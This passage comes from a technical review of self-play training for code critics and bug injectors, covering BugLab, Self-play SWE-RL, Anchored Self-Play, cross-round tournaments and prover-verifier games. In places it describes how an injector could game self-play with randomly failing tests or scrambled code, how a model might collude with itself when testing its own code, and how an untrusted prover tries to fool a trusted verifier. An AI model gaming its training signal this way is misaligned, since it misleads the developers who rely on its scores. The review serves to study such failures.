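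The injector's mix of bug types also moved away from the mix in real code. Swapped arguments make up 11.9% of the real bugs in PyPIBugs and 8.4% of random bugs, but 23.8% of the trained injector's bugs. About 24% of the trained injector's bugs would have to change category to match the real mix, compared with 19% of random ones. Allamanis and colleagues conclude that it generates "hard to find, but not necessarily realistic bugs". Still, the critic trained on these bugs did better on real bugs than the critic trained on random ones. A critic can therefore improve even as the injector's bugs become somewhat less realistic, at least for the length of training they tried.

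### Self-play SWE-RL, a fixer for whole repositories

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses one 32-billion-parameter model as both injector and fixer, with different instructions for each role. The injector gets a software repository in a sandbox and has to work out how to run the tests. It then breaks the code by deleting parts of it or undoing changes from the project's history. Finally, it removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug.

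Automatic checks confirm that the bug is real. A minimum number of tests must pass before the change and fail after it. Restoring any one of the altered files must also make at least one failing test pass, which shows that each file contributes to the bug. The fixer then receives the broken repository and the tests that the injector removed, which specify how the code should behave. If a repair fails, the resulting code can become a new task. These second-generation bugs are closer to natural errors because the fixer made them while trying to get the code right.

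The injector's reward depends on s, the share of (typically eight) repair attempts that succeed. It is 1 − 1.8s when some attempts succeed and others fail, −0.8 when all succeed or all fail, and −1 when the bug fails the checks. If each attempt at a valid bug succeeds with probability p, the injector's expected reward works out as

expected reward = 1 − 1.8 × [p + (1 − p)⁸]

This is highest when p is about 0.26 (Wei and colleagues give a rounder figure of about 0.2). An injector that learned its task perfectly would keep the fixer's success rate at roughly one in four, so the in-game score would not measure progress here either.

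Wei and colleagues measure progress outside self-play. Over 150 training steps, the share of issues the model resolved rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from real software projects, and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 harder ones. Both benchmarks describe each issue in ordinary language. The fixer never saw such descriptions in self-play, so the gains do not come only from familiarity with the training format.

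They also plot both scores over the course of training, alongside those of a model trained in the same software environments on human-written issue descriptions and tests. The self-play model stays ahead throughout. They put the standard error of comparisons on SWE-bench Verified at about 2 points, so the overall gain of 10.4 points is about five standard errors. The lead over the human-data model is harder to judge, because they show it only in a chart and report no repeated training runs. The same random variation affects neighbouring points on one training curve, so a consistent lead along the curve is weaker evidence than the same lead in several separate runs.

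SWE-bench Verified has lost credibility since then. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions, and OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI (2026) rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. These faults matter more for comparing different companies' models than for comparing checkpoints of one model. Faulty tests on about 82 of the 500 problems lower the highest possible score, but neither they nor problems the starting model had already seen would produce a 10-point rise during training. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro also supports the result.

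The experiments give less support to the idea that competition between the two roles drove the improvement. Wei and colleagues got almost as good results when they rewarded the injector only for valid bugs and ignored how often the fixer succeeded. They suggest that a single success rate from a few attempts is too noisy for the injector to learn much from it. Training only on repair, with bugs saved from earlier self-play runs, did worse than full self-play, and training only on injection made the model worse at resolving issues. Having one model keep practising both tasks on new bugs seems to help, whether or not the injector targets the fixer's weaknesses.

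The results also depended on the injector's instructions. Simply asking for bugs led to trivial one-line changes and the weakest results. A mixture of deleting code and undoing historical changes gave the best results, perhaps because old versions of a project contain more varied and realistic problems.

Wei and colleagues also explain how a stronger injector could stop the fixer from learning. If the injector controls the tests, it could write one that fails at random, at whatever rate gives its ideal success rate regardless of what the fixer does. If it can't change the tests, it could add a random failure to the program and scramble the code so thoroughly that no one could find the failure. It could also test only one narrow skill, such as multiplying ever longer numbers, and adjust the difficulty as the fixer improves. In each case the game would look well balanced while the fixer learned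 nothing useful. They present these as theoretical risks and recommend limiting how far self-play runs and grounding it in varied real code.

### Adversarial unit tests

A test writer looks for inputs that expose errors already in a program, without changing the code. In *ACE*, a workshop paper by Huang, Yu and Wei (2026), one model alternates between writing programs and writing test inputs meant to make those programs crash or run forever. In each round, the model writes 16 programs and 16 inputs for each competition problem. An input counts as good if it breaks some but not all of the programs. The model then trains on its best programs and learns to favour good inputs.

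This is close to what a critic does, and running the program confirms the verdict. But the inputs come without expected outputs, so they can expose only crashes and timeouts. A program that left out the teacher in the pens problem and printed 24 instead of 22 would pass them all. An input that breaks the problem's rules could also crash a correct program. Huang and colleagues discard inputs that crash all 16 programs, but an invalid input that crashes only some of them could still count as good.

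Accuracy rises at first and levels off after four or five rounds, both on the training problems and on held-out problems from CodeContests, a collection of competition tasks. The values for each round appear only in a chart, based on runs with a tenth of the training data. After five rounds on all the data, the four-billion-parameter version solved 46.7% of the CodeContests problems on the first attempt, up from 41.7% before training. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark outside the training collection, rose from 32.4% to 37.5%.

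These scores measure the model's programs, and Huang and colleagues do not report what share of faulty programs the test inputs expose in each round. The plateau could mean that the test writer stopped finding new errors, or that it kept finding them but the program writer stopped learning from them.

It is also unclear how much the adversarial inputs contribute. To enter the training data, a program has to pass at least 80% of the dataset's own tests but only 30% of the adversarial inputs, so much of the selection depends on existing tests. Huang and colleagues replaced the trained test writer with one that produced varied tests without adversarial training, and accuracy on CodeContests fell from 34.8% to 30.7%. However, in their main results the full system scores 46.7% with the same model, benchmark and number of rounds. They do not explain the difference, and 34.8% is lower than the untrained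 model's score in the main results. Another variant, which kept the adversarial instructions but never trained the test writer, scored only 24.9%. Neither of these test writers learned from self-play, yet their scores differ by more than the apparent benefit of the full system over random tests.

Other projects train the test writer as a separate model. In *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwang and Lee alternate between training one model to write tests and another to write code. According to a survey, *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), this method still depends on reference programs during training. In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) also use two models, arguing that a single model may collude with itself if it can see the code it is testing.

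### Anchored Self-Play, a fixer tested on four kinds of bug

Choi and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether progress against an injector carries over to other bugs. Their fixer is a seven-billion-parameter coding model that shares its weights with the injector. To test it, they built BugSourceBench, which pairs each programming task with four broken programs from different sources. All four share the same task and unit tests, so a difference in score between sources comes from the broken programs.

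For the "human" source, two annotators planted one to four small edits in a correct solution. For the "human-edited" source, annotators changed a faulty draft by GPT-5 mini but kept it faulty. The other broken programs are unedited failed solutions by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and gpt-oss-20b, and only these are fully natural errors. Annotators made the "human" bugs on request, although they had instructions to imitate realistic developer mistakes.

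Choi and colleagues train on 900 tasks and test on 127 others. The fixer gets one attempt at each bug, and the table shows the percentage it repairs.

| Training | Human | Human-edited | Qwen-7B errors | gpt-oss-20b errors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 30.8 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 25.8 |
| Fixer only, frozen injector | 58.3 | 30.7 | 10.2 | 12.6 | 27.9 |
| Standard self-play | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 | 29.1 |
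| Anchored self-play | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 36.1 |

Standard self-play looks mildly helpful in the table, with scores above the untrained model's on every source. The training curves look worse because they include the late decline described earlier, which was steepest on the two sources that involve people. The table probably doesn't show this decline because Choi and colleagues choose checkpoints on 81 validation tasks with bugs from the same four sources, which would tend to select a fixer from before the decline. A developer without such a validation set would not know when to stop training.

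Another table in the paper may show how large the decline can be. It lists standard self-play with an average of 20.9%, not 29.1%, and a score of 31.7% on human bugs, about half the figure above. Choi and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. The second table may come from a later checkpoint, which would fit its much lower scores on human and human-edited bugs and its slightly higher scores on the models' own errors (12.6% and 15.0%).

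### The two anchors

Choi and colleagues blame the decline on distribution drift. To counter it, they use a reference pool of 900 bugs from the training tasks, drawn equally from the four sources.

One anchor keeps the fixer practising on realistic examples by replacing the injector's bug with one from the pool in some training episodes. Only the fixer learns from these episodes, because the injector did not write the bug. When Choi and colleagues updated the injector as well, the average score fell from 36.1% to 33.6%.

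The other anchor changes the injector's reward. A separate model turns each edit, meaning the difference between the correct and the broken program, into a list of numbers. The similarity score is the average closeness of the new edit to the five most similar edits in the pool, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For a valid bug, the reward becomes

reward = difficulty reward + 0.20 × (similarity − recent average similarity)

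with a cap on the size of the part in brackets. Subtracting the recent average means that the injector gains only by writing bugs more like the reference bugs than its usual output. The bonus is small compared with the full difficulty reward of 1, so a realistic bug that is far too easy still earns little.

Each anchor alone raised the average only slightly. Adding reference bugs to the fixer's training raised it from 29.1% to 29.5%, and adding the similarity reward instead raised it to 30.9%. Using both raised it to 36.1%. Choi and colleagues suggest that the anchors address different problems, since the similarity reward changes what the injector writes and the reference bugs protect the fixer while the injector changes.

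The comparison also suggests that training the injector matters little without the similarity reward. The "fixer only" model, which also trained on reference bugs but against an injector that never changed, scored 27.9%, while self-play with reference bugs scored 29.5%. This 1.6-point difference is too small to distinguish from chance on 127 tasks.

### How far the improvement carries over

Anchoring added 7.0 points to the average. It added about 11 points on the two models' errors and 3.4 points on the human and human-edited bugs combined. Within that second group, the gain was 5.5 points on human-edited drafts and 1.3 points, or about two tasks, on bugs that people planted in correct code. A score of 65% on 127 tasks has a standard error of about 4 points, so the 1.3-point gain is too small to show that anchoring helps with planted human bugs beyond preventing the late decline.

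The 12.6-point gain on Qwen-7B errors is almost three standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent. These errors are the most interesting ones for self-play because the fixer started from the same Qwen model, so it had to repair the kind of mistakes it makes itself. Before training, it repaired only 7.1% of them.

However, the reference pool contains errors by the same two models as the test. The experiments with narrower pools show how much this matters. With only human references, the average score on the two models' errors was 11.4%, barely above the 10.7% of standard self-play. With only model references it was 15.4%, and with the mixed pool 21.3%. The large gains therefore seem to require examples of the kind of error the fixer will later face. The pattern is different for human bugs, where the score was 65.4% with only model references and 65.0% with the mixed pool. (The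 printed averages for the two narrow pools appear to have changed places. The scores by source give 32.0% for human references and 34.5% for model references.)

Anchored self-play also did best on DebugBench, an outside dataset of 1,340 faulty Python programs based on a different kind of programming exercise. The untrained model repaired 55.0% of the programs, the model trained with standard self-play 58.7%, and the one trained with anchored self-play 60.3%. Anchoring's 7.0-point advantage over standard self-play shrank to 1.6 points here, less than one standard error. Both kinds of self-play still seem to have helped.

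Choi and colleagues also tried to prevent drift by restricting the injector to small mechanical changes of the kind BugLab uses. The fixer trained this way averaged 23.4% on BugSourceBench, below the untrained model. Giving the injector and the fixer separate weights did not remove the drift either. Standard self-play averaged 19.6% with separate weights and 20.9% with shared weights. Both figures come from the table with the unexplained lower scores.

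In a reported replication with a different starting model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, standard self-play slightly lowered the scores on human and human-edited bugs, while anchoring raised the scores on all four bug sources. But the gains from anchoring over the untrained model match those in the Qwen experiment to one decimal place on every source: 6.7, 6.2, 14.2 and 14.3 points. The changes from training only the fixer also match exactly on all four. Two separate training runs would be very unlikely to agree this closely, so the replication should not count as independent evidence until someone explains the match.

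### Which results concern finding flaws

BugLab provides the only direct evidence here about a critic on real bugs. Compared with renewed random bugs, its trained injector raised the share of real bugs located by 4.3 points, but accuracy at choosing the repair by only 1.5 points. This supports the claim that a learned injector can train a better critic than random bugs can. Without a curve of performance over training, though, the results don't show whether the critic was still improving, had levelled off or had started to get worse.

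Self-play SWE-RL and Anchored Self-Play report gains in repair. Their fixers never have to recognise correct code, so a fixer that changed working programs would not be penalised. They also get information about the error that a critic would lack. Choi and colleagues tested the effect of such information by giving GPT-5.2 the same faulty programs with and without the output of the failed tests. It repaired 50.4% of the gpt-oss-20b errors with the output and 17.3% without it, but 67.7% of the human bugs either way.

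The decline is a reason to check for the same problem in critics, because an injector rewarded only for valid and difficult errors could drift in the same way whichever opponent it trains. ACE's test writer finds flaws, but the published curve tracks the quality of the programs rather than how well the test writer finds flaws.

BugSourceBench could test critics with little extra work, because each task includes a correct solution. A critic could read that solution and the four broken programs without seeing any test output, then judge which are flawed. The human bugs would make the cleanest comparison, since each differs from its correct counterpart by only a few edits.

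## Tournaments between checkpoints of different rounds

In a tournament, developers test the critic from every round on flaws from the injector of every round, and the results fill the cross-round matrix. Unlike a held-out flaw set, a tournament includes flaws from the critic's own opponents. Researchers in evolutionary computing devised such tournaments in the 1990s, when they were evolving simulated predators and prey against each other and could not tell from the scores whether either side was improving.

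### Ancestors, descendants and dominance

An evolutionary program tests a population of candidate solutions, copies the best ones with small random changes, and repeats. When populations compete, each adapts to the other (Red Queen dynamics), so a flat score may hide progress on both sides. *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2004) traces the term to the biologist Van Valen, who found in 1973 that species within a group go extinct at a constant rate, although one might expect adaptation to protect later species better. He proposed that competitors also adapt, which offsets each species' gains.

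In 1995, Cliff and Miller proposed a way to detect such hidden progress. They saved the best individual of every generation and, after the run, tested each one against the best opponents of its own and all earlier generations. They displayed the results as a triangle of shaded cells, called a CIAO plot ("current individual against ancestral opponents"). If individuals improve steadily, the shading changes smoothly, because they beat the oldest opponents by the widest margin. A regular cycle produces diagonal bands, because an individual beats recent opponents, loses to somewhat older ones and beats those older still.

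Cartlidge and Bullock sorted 22 published plots and found smooth progress in eight, no progress in four, and an irregular "tartan" of rectangles in the other ten. None had regular bands. Some researchers had taken tartan patterns as evidence of cycling. Cartlidge and Bullock tested this by evolving players of rock-paper-scissors, a game in which cycles are easy to produce and check. Irregular cycles did produce tartan plots, but so could random drift. A patchy plot can therefore show that abilities are gained and lost, but not why, so they recommend examining the strategies as well.

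Nolfi and Floreano's *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* uses a master tournament, which also tests each generation against future opponents and so fills the whole square. They evolved small wheeled robots in simulation for 100 generations, in ten separate runs. The predators had a simple camera, and the prey could drive twice as fast. In an ideal arms race, predators would catch all prey from earlier generations and prey would escape all predators from earlier generations, so the wins would divide the square along its diagonal. In the best of the ten runs, both halves looked about the same. Averaged over all ten, performance against the full set of opponents did not rise. The robots found good strategies, but in later generations these were often replaced by narrower ones that worked better against current opponents.

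A master tournament usually ranks individuals by how many opponents they beat. Stanley and Miikkulainen (2004), in *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, point out that a strategy A that beats 499 of 500 opponents would then rank above a strategy B that beats 498, even if B beats A whenever they meet. Their alternative, the dominance tournament, starts a list with the champion of the first generation and adds a later champion only if it beats every strategy already on the list. One strategy beats another by winning more of 288 games played from varied starting positions. The list therefore can't contain a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In their 13 main runs of 500 generations each, the list grew to about 15 strategies on average.

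This takes far fewer games than a master tournament because most champions never play each other. But Miconi and Channon note in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures* that it discards a lot of information. An early champion left off the list may still beat the latest champion on it.

### Historical and global progress in 150,000 generations

Researchers can measure historical progress by testing an individual against saved past opponents. They cannot test global progress directly, because it covers all possible opponents, so they estimate it using opponents the individual never met, such as those from later generations.

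Simione and Nolfi evolved predator and prey robots for 150,000 generations, five times under each of three procedures, and ran a master tournament on every 10,000th generation. In their main procedure, ten robots at a time trained against ten opponents. The robots then faced all 80 opponents in the other population, which tended to eliminate those that had improved only against their ten training opponents. A control procedure trained every robot against all 80 opponents and omitted this filtering step.

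Under the main procedure, predators from the last generation scored about 0.25 against prey of their own time and about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. Simione and Nolfi count such a gap as historical progress, and find significant gaps up to generation 130,000 for predators and 140,000 for prey. But because the comparison holds the predator fixed and changes the prey, it shows only that prey became harder for that predator to catch.

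Their test for global progress measures a predator's own gain better because it holds the opponents fixed. Predators from generation 80,000 did significantly better against the final prey than predators from generation 30,000. Prey from generation 120,000 did better against the final predators than prey from generation 70,000. The researchers found no further significant gains after those points, although with five runs per procedure they could easily have missed small ones. They found neither kind of progress under the control procedure, so competition alone was not enough in this experiment, even with 80 different opponents to train against.

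### Running a tournament for critics

Two critics never play each other, so they can only be compared through the injectors they both face. One critic comes closest to dominating another when, against every injector, it misses no more flaws than the other does, and against at least one it misses fewer.

Developers need to save the critic and the injector before self-play begins and at the end of each round. After training, they give every injector the same held-out problems, instructions and sampling settings, and collect from each an equal number of flaws that pass the validity check. Every critic then judges all the flaws and the unaltered originals under identical conditions, and the developers save each verdict.

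With six critics, six injectors and 500 flaws from each injector, the tournament takes 6 × 6 × 500 = 18,000 critiques. Critiquing the original solutions adds 3,000 if all six injectors altered the same 500 solutions, or 18,000 if every flaw has a different original. Using the same solutions requires fewer critiques and makes the columns easier to compare, but it limits the test to solutions that every injector managed to break, which may be the easiest to break.

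The number of critiques grows with the square of the number of checkpoints. Thirty critics and thirty injectors would need 450,000 critiques at 500 flaws per pairing. Miconi and Channon had the same problem with 500 generations of simulated creatures, so they sampled about every tenth champion and cut the number of contests by a factor of 100. They argue that this loses only short-lived changes and makes long-term trends easier to see. A developer with thirty checkpoints could start with six, spread evenly over training, and add more where something seems to have changed.

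Some critic studies have published parts of such a matrix. Chen and colleagues report win rates for SPC in six of nine cells, but no false-alarm rates. Allamanis and colleagues tested one fixed critic on successive copies of their injector, which gives a single row.

### A four-round example

The following results are invented. Each injector supplied 500 confirmed flaws, and the last column gives each critic's false-alarm rate on the originals.

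| Miss rate, % | Injector 1 | Injector 2 | Injector 3 | Injector 4 | Average | False alarms, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | 30 | 45 | 57 | 63 | 48.8 | 12 |
| Critic 2 | 19 | 32 | 41 | 47 | 34.8 | 12 |
| Critic 3 | 14 | 23 | 32 | 37 | 26.5 | 13 |
| Critic 4 | 26 | 19 | 23 | 24 | 23.0 | 12 |

The training log would contain only the diagonal values (30, 32, 32 and 24), which suggest that nothing changed for three rounds and that the critic improved in the fourth.

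From critic 1 to critic 3, the miss rate falls in every column, by between 16 and 26 points. The injector's own improvement hid these large gains. Critic 1's row shows how much the injector improved, with the miss rate rising from 30% against injector 1 to 63% against injector 4.

In the fourth round, the miss rate keeps falling for injectors 2, 3 and 4, but rises from 14% to 26% for injector 1. Critic 4 is almost as bad at catching injector 1's flaws as critic 1 was. Its false-alarm rate has hardly changed, so a different flagging threshold doesn't explain the rise. Critic 4 has the best average and the best in-game result, but a developer whose users make the kind of error that injector 1 planted would do better to keep critic 3.

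The injector's row-by-row gain also disappears by the end. Critic 4 misses more of injector 1's flaws than of any other injector's, so one injector is stronger than another only relative to a particular critic.

Cells close to 0% or 100% need careful interpretation. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025) describes a known failure of competitive evolution called detachment, in which one side gets so far ahead that the other no longer receives a useful training signal and begins to drift. In a matrix, the cells for such a pair would be near 0% or 100%. If every critic misses 1% of an injector's flaws, that column can't show which critic is best, and including it in the average makes the critics look more alike.

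### Testing for a loss against any injector

The rise from 14% to 26% is clearly more than chance. If the two critics judged separate samples of 500 flaws, the difference has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the rise is nearly five standard errors. But a developer who searches a large matrix for cells that got worse will find some by chance, and should use a stricter standard for each cell than for a single planned comparison.

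To show that a new critic is at least as good as the old one against every injector, the developer should decide beforehand how large a loss would be acceptable, say five percentage points. The new critic passes against an injector if the 95% upper confidence limit on the rise in its miss rate is below five points, and it passes overall only if it passes against every injector. Finding no significant loss in any cell is not enough, because a small test would rarely detect one. No correction for multiple tests is necessary, because the critic must pass all of them.

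A critic that has not gotten worse can still fail this test. Suppose the old and new critics both miss 20% of every injector's flaws. If they judge separate samples of 500 flaws, the new critic passes against one injector about 63% of the time and against all four only about 16% of the time. If they judge the same flaws and disagree on a tenth of them, a paired analysis raises these figures to about 97% and 89%. The figures for all four assume that results against different injectors are independent. Saving individual verdicts, which the paired analysis requires, therefore helps more than a modest increase in the number of flaws.

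### Where a single rating fails

It is tempting to reduce the matrix to one number per checkpoint. A common model gives critic i a skill a_i and injector j a difficulty b_j:

P(catch) = sigmoid(a_i − b_j) = 1 ÷ [1 + e^−(a_i − b_j)]

If skill equals difficulty, the critic catches half the flaws. Adding the same amount to every skill and difficulty doesn't change the predicted catch rates, so one value must be fixed, such as b_1 = 0. Maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, then finds the skills and difficulties that reproduce each critic's total catches and the total catches against each injector.

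In the example, the fitted skills are 0.6, 1.2, 1.6 and 1.8, and the difficulties are 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0. Both players seem to have improved in every round. Subtracting the model's predicted miss rates from the observed ones shows what these ratings leave out.

| Observed minus predicted miss rate, points | Injector 1 | Injector 2 | Injector 3 | Injector 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | −5 | 0 | +2 | +3 |
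| Critic 2 | −4 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Critic 3 | −3 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Critic 4 | +12 | −1 | −4 | −7 |

The model predicts that critic 4 will miss 14% of injector 1's flaws, but critic 4 actually misses 26%, a difference of about eight times the cell's standard error. Critic 4 also does better than predicted on the newest flaws. Together, these results are typical of a critic that forgets old errors while it adapts to new ones.

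Critic 4's lapse also causes the small negative residuals above the +12. It makes injector 1 look harder than it was for the first three critics, so they seem to do better than the model predicts. Fitting the model to those three critics alone brings every residual below one point. With the difficulties from that fit, critic 4's skill would be about 1.0 judging by injector 1's flaws and 2.5 judging by injector 4's, so no single rating can describe it.

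Residuals are also less sensitive than ratings to a change in a critic's flagging threshold. A critic that lowers its threshold will catch more flaws from every injector, so its rating rises even though it discriminates no better. On the model's scale, the rise is about the same in each column, so it has little effect on the residuals. To compare the critics' overall skill, a developer should still use their false-alarm rates or compute d′ for each cell.

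The Elo system, which ranks chess players, uses the same curve on a different scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. It therefore has the same limitation, which is most severe in non-transitive games, where A beating B and B beating C does not imply that A beats C. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, Elo predicts from these two results that A beats C 84% of the time. But if C beats A 70% of the time, the best fit gives all three the same rating and predicts 50% for every game, so the ratings contain no information about who beats whom.

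Critics and injectors can produce the same result. In matrix B from the introductory example, each critic was good only against its own injector, but the model gives all critics one rating and all injectors another. It therefore predicts a miss rate of 40% in each of the nine cells, though no observed rate is 40%. The co-adaptation shows only in the residuals, which are −10 percentage points on the diagonal and +5 elsewhere.

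Testing only neighbouring checkpoints makes this problem worse. If each of four players beats the one before it 64% of the time, Elo adds about 100 points at each step and puts the last player 300 points above the first, which implies that it wins 85% of their games. But the last player might lose to the first, and matches between neighbours would never show it. In the four-round example, a developer might save money by filling only the diagonal and the cells next to it. A fit to those ten cells predicts that critic 4 misses less than 10% of injector 1's flaws, but it actually misses 26%. A developer who can't fill every cell should prioritise the corners of the matrix where the oldest and newest checkpoints meet.

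Ratings also depend on which injectors are included. If the developer had saved three almost identical copies of injector 1, critic 3's average miss rate would be 22.3% and critic 4's 24.0%, and their ranks would swap. Switching from averages to ratings does not remove this dependence, because when every critic is tested on the same flaws, the fitted skills always rank the critics in the same order as their averages. The developer has to decide which injectors should count, and by how much.

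### Opponents the critic has already met

A good result against past injectors is weaker evidence of improvement if the critic trained on their flaws, as the critics in Juneja et al. and Kirchner et al. did. Testing on held-out problems prevents such a critic from relying on memory of individual flaws, but it can still recognise patterns in an injector's flaws. Its results then show that it has retained what it learned, but not that it can handle new kinds of flaws.

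Nolfi and Floreano evolved robots against a "hall of fame" of all previous champions. According to Simione and Nolfi, these robots kept getting better against the opponents in the archive but were less effective than robots evolved without it. Simione and Nolfi suggest that the archive led to solutions that fitted its members too closely. A matrix of results between these robots and their own ancestors would still have shown strong historical progress.

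The cells above the diagonal are better evidence because they pair a critic with injectors that did not exist when it trained. In the four-round example, neither critic 1 nor critic 2 had met injectors 3 and 4, and critic 2's miss rate is 16 points lower than critic 1's against each. That gain can't come from familiarity with those two injectors. The newest critic has no such cells, so critic 4's 13-point lead over critic 3 on injector 4's flaws could come from general skill or just from practice against injector 4. A matrix from one run is therefore least informative about the latest round, which is usually the one the developer most wants to judge.

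### Injectors that often fail

Injectors also differ in how often they produce a real error. At SPC's rates, collecting 500 real errors would take the injector about 2,300 attempts before self-play and 1,500 after two rounds. The miss rate excludes attempts that produce no real error, so it measures how well an injector hides its real errors, not how often its attempts fool a critic. Developers should publish the number of attempts next to each column.

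A low success rate also makes a column less accurate, because more of the edits are harmless and the validity check may wrongly confirm some of them as errors. Suppose the check confirms every real error but also 2% of harmless edits. Injector P makes a real error in 20% of its attempts and injector Q in 60%. Among the confirmed flaws, about 7.4% of P's and 1.3% of Q's are actually correct work. A critic that misses 20% of real errors from both injectors and accepts 90% of correct work will appear to miss 25.2% of P's flaws and 20.9% of Q's, so P will seem better at hiding its errors only because it fails more often to make them.

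If injectors get more reliable over training, this bias makes the early ones look harder than they were. It affects all critics in a column similarly, so it distorts comparisons between critics less than comparisons between injectors. But it lowers the scores of critics that accept more correct work by a larger amount. A human check of perhaps 50 confirmed flaws per injector would show whether the bias is large enough to matter.

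### Injectors from independent runs

All opponents in a single run share a history, so even a perfect record against them can be misleading. Miconi and Channon evolved simulated creatures that compete for a cube. In one population, several of the sampled champions beat every opponent their own run had produced. They then tested these champions against the champions of other populations, including those from a second run. Some came close to the maximum of 150 wins, while others did much worse.

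They also compared two populations. The first contained champions that beat every opponent in their own run, and the second contained none. Yet after the earliest generations, the second population was clearly better against the wider field. It had no such champions because its members had developed against tougher opponents, and a matrix from either run could not have revealed this.

Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, therefore recommend using opponents from independent runs to estimate global progress, and treat results against future opponents from the same run as only an indication. For critics, a developer would repeat the whole self-play procedure with new random seeds, then test each run's critics on flaws from the other runs' injectors. Three runs of four rounds give 12 critics and 12 injectors, or 144 pairings, of which 96 are between different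 runs. Testing all 144 takes 72,000 critiques at 500 flaws per injector. To judge the critics of only one run, a developer can test those four critics on the final injectors of the other two runs, which takes 4,000 critiques.

Suppose the critics from the four-round example miss 48%, 41%, 36% and 39% of those outside flaws. From the first critic to the last, the average miss rate fell by 26 points within their own run but by only 9 on outside flaws, so roughly a third of the apparent gain carried over. The fourth critic had the best average within the run but was slightly worse than the third at finding other injectors' flaws. The paired test would be needed to judge whether this 3-point rise in the miss rate is real, and a single training run would not show that a fourth round usually has this effect.

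New seeds alone may not make the runs very different. If all injectors start from the same model, learn from the same examples and choose from the same list of error types, they may well end up planting the same kinds of errors. Starting some from another model family, or with different instructions, would make the test harder. The errors would still all be planted, so the tournament can't replace a test on natural errors.

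Developers may also want to train on such a varied set of opponents. One of the four methods that Nolfi and Pagliuca compare does this by evolving ten populations against a shared archive, to which all ten contribute champions. This could also help critics, but once a critic has trained against another run's injectors, those injectors are no longer unseen opponents. A developer who pools several runs for training should hold out at least one more run for testing.

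## Training new attackers against a frozen critic

The injectors in a tournament have finished training, so they cannot adapt to the critic they face. To test a critic against an attacker that can adapt, developers freeze the critic, train a new injector against it, and count the training steps the injector needs before it reliably fools the critic. They repeat this for the critic from every round, using the same starting model and training recipe for each injector. If a new injector needs 1,000 steps against the round-1 critic and 5,000 against the round-3 critic, the later critic is harder to exploit, at least for that kind of attacker.

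### What a fresh attacker adds to stored flaws

At each step, the attacker writes a batch of solutions, the frozen critic scores them, and a reinforcement learning update makes the best-rewarded solutions more likely. An independent check, such as a known final answer, confirms which solutions are wrong. The result for critic i is

T(i) = the first training step at which the attacker meets the success criterion

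Testing on stored flaws can't find a weakness this way. Suppose a critic for the pens problem has learned to redo every multiplication and to count the teacher, but never checks a subtraction. If the stored flaws contain only wrong products and missing teachers, its miss rate on them is zero. A new injector would produce many kinds of error at first. Once a solution ending in "84 − 62 = 24" earned a reward, training would make such errors more common, and the injector might soon produce little else.

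*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) distinguishes a critic's average loss from its worst-case loss. A score on stored flaws estimates the average loss for one collection of flaws. A newly trained attacker searches for the worst case, but the highest loss it finds is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

As with miss rates, T means little unless developers control for false alarms. Before the attack, they can set each critic's threshold so that all critics flag the same share of correct solutions, say 10%. Or they can count an attack as successful only when wrong solutions score as high as correct ones.

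The success criterion can also change which critic looks better. The figures in this invented example are the percentage of the attacker's solutions that are both wrong and accepted by the critic.

| Training steps | Against critic 1 | Against critic 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 9 |
| 2,000 | 41 | 30 |
| 4,000 | 58 | 64 |

The attacker reaches a 25% success rate after about 1,160 training steps against critic 1 and 1,760 against critic 3, so critic 3 looks more robust by that threshold. But the attacker reaches 60% against critic 3 after about 3,760 steps and still hasn't reached it against critic 1 after 4,000. Critic 3 might have fewer weaknesses that are easy to find, but one that the attacker can exploit on most problems once it finds it. Developers should therefore publish the whole curve of success rate against training steps.

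### The first prover-verifier games

Training new attackers against a frozen critic goes back to Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. In their game, a powerful but untrusted prover sends a message to a weaker, trusted verifier, which then answers a yes-or-no question. The prover always argues for "yes", even when the correct answer is "no". They warn that the verifier's accuracy during training is a poor measure of success, because the verifier may have learned the prover's "tell", an incidental feature of its messages that correlates with the right answer. They also wanted the verifier to withstand provers more capable than the one it trained with.

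They therefore froze the verifier and attacked it in two ways. They continued to train the prover against it, and they used a numerical optimiser to adjust the messages directly to maximise the verifier's confidence in "yes". The first attacker is not quite fresh, because it starts from the existing prover, but it can still adapt while the verifier stays fixed.

One of the two tasks uses small images of red and blue squares, with one plus sign in each image. The verifier has to decide whether the plus is blue, but it can process only part of the image, so the prover suggests where to look. When there was no blue plus, the trained prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch, and the verifier learned to reject it. Once frozen, the verifier accepted none of the optimised prover's false claims and about 1% of the false claims in the directly optimised messages. A verifier trained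 with an always-helpful prover accepted every false claim.

(The tables in the paper label these figures "precision", but a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of zero, which is what they list for the second verifier. The captions also use the word "specificity", the share of false claims rejected, and that reading makes sense.)

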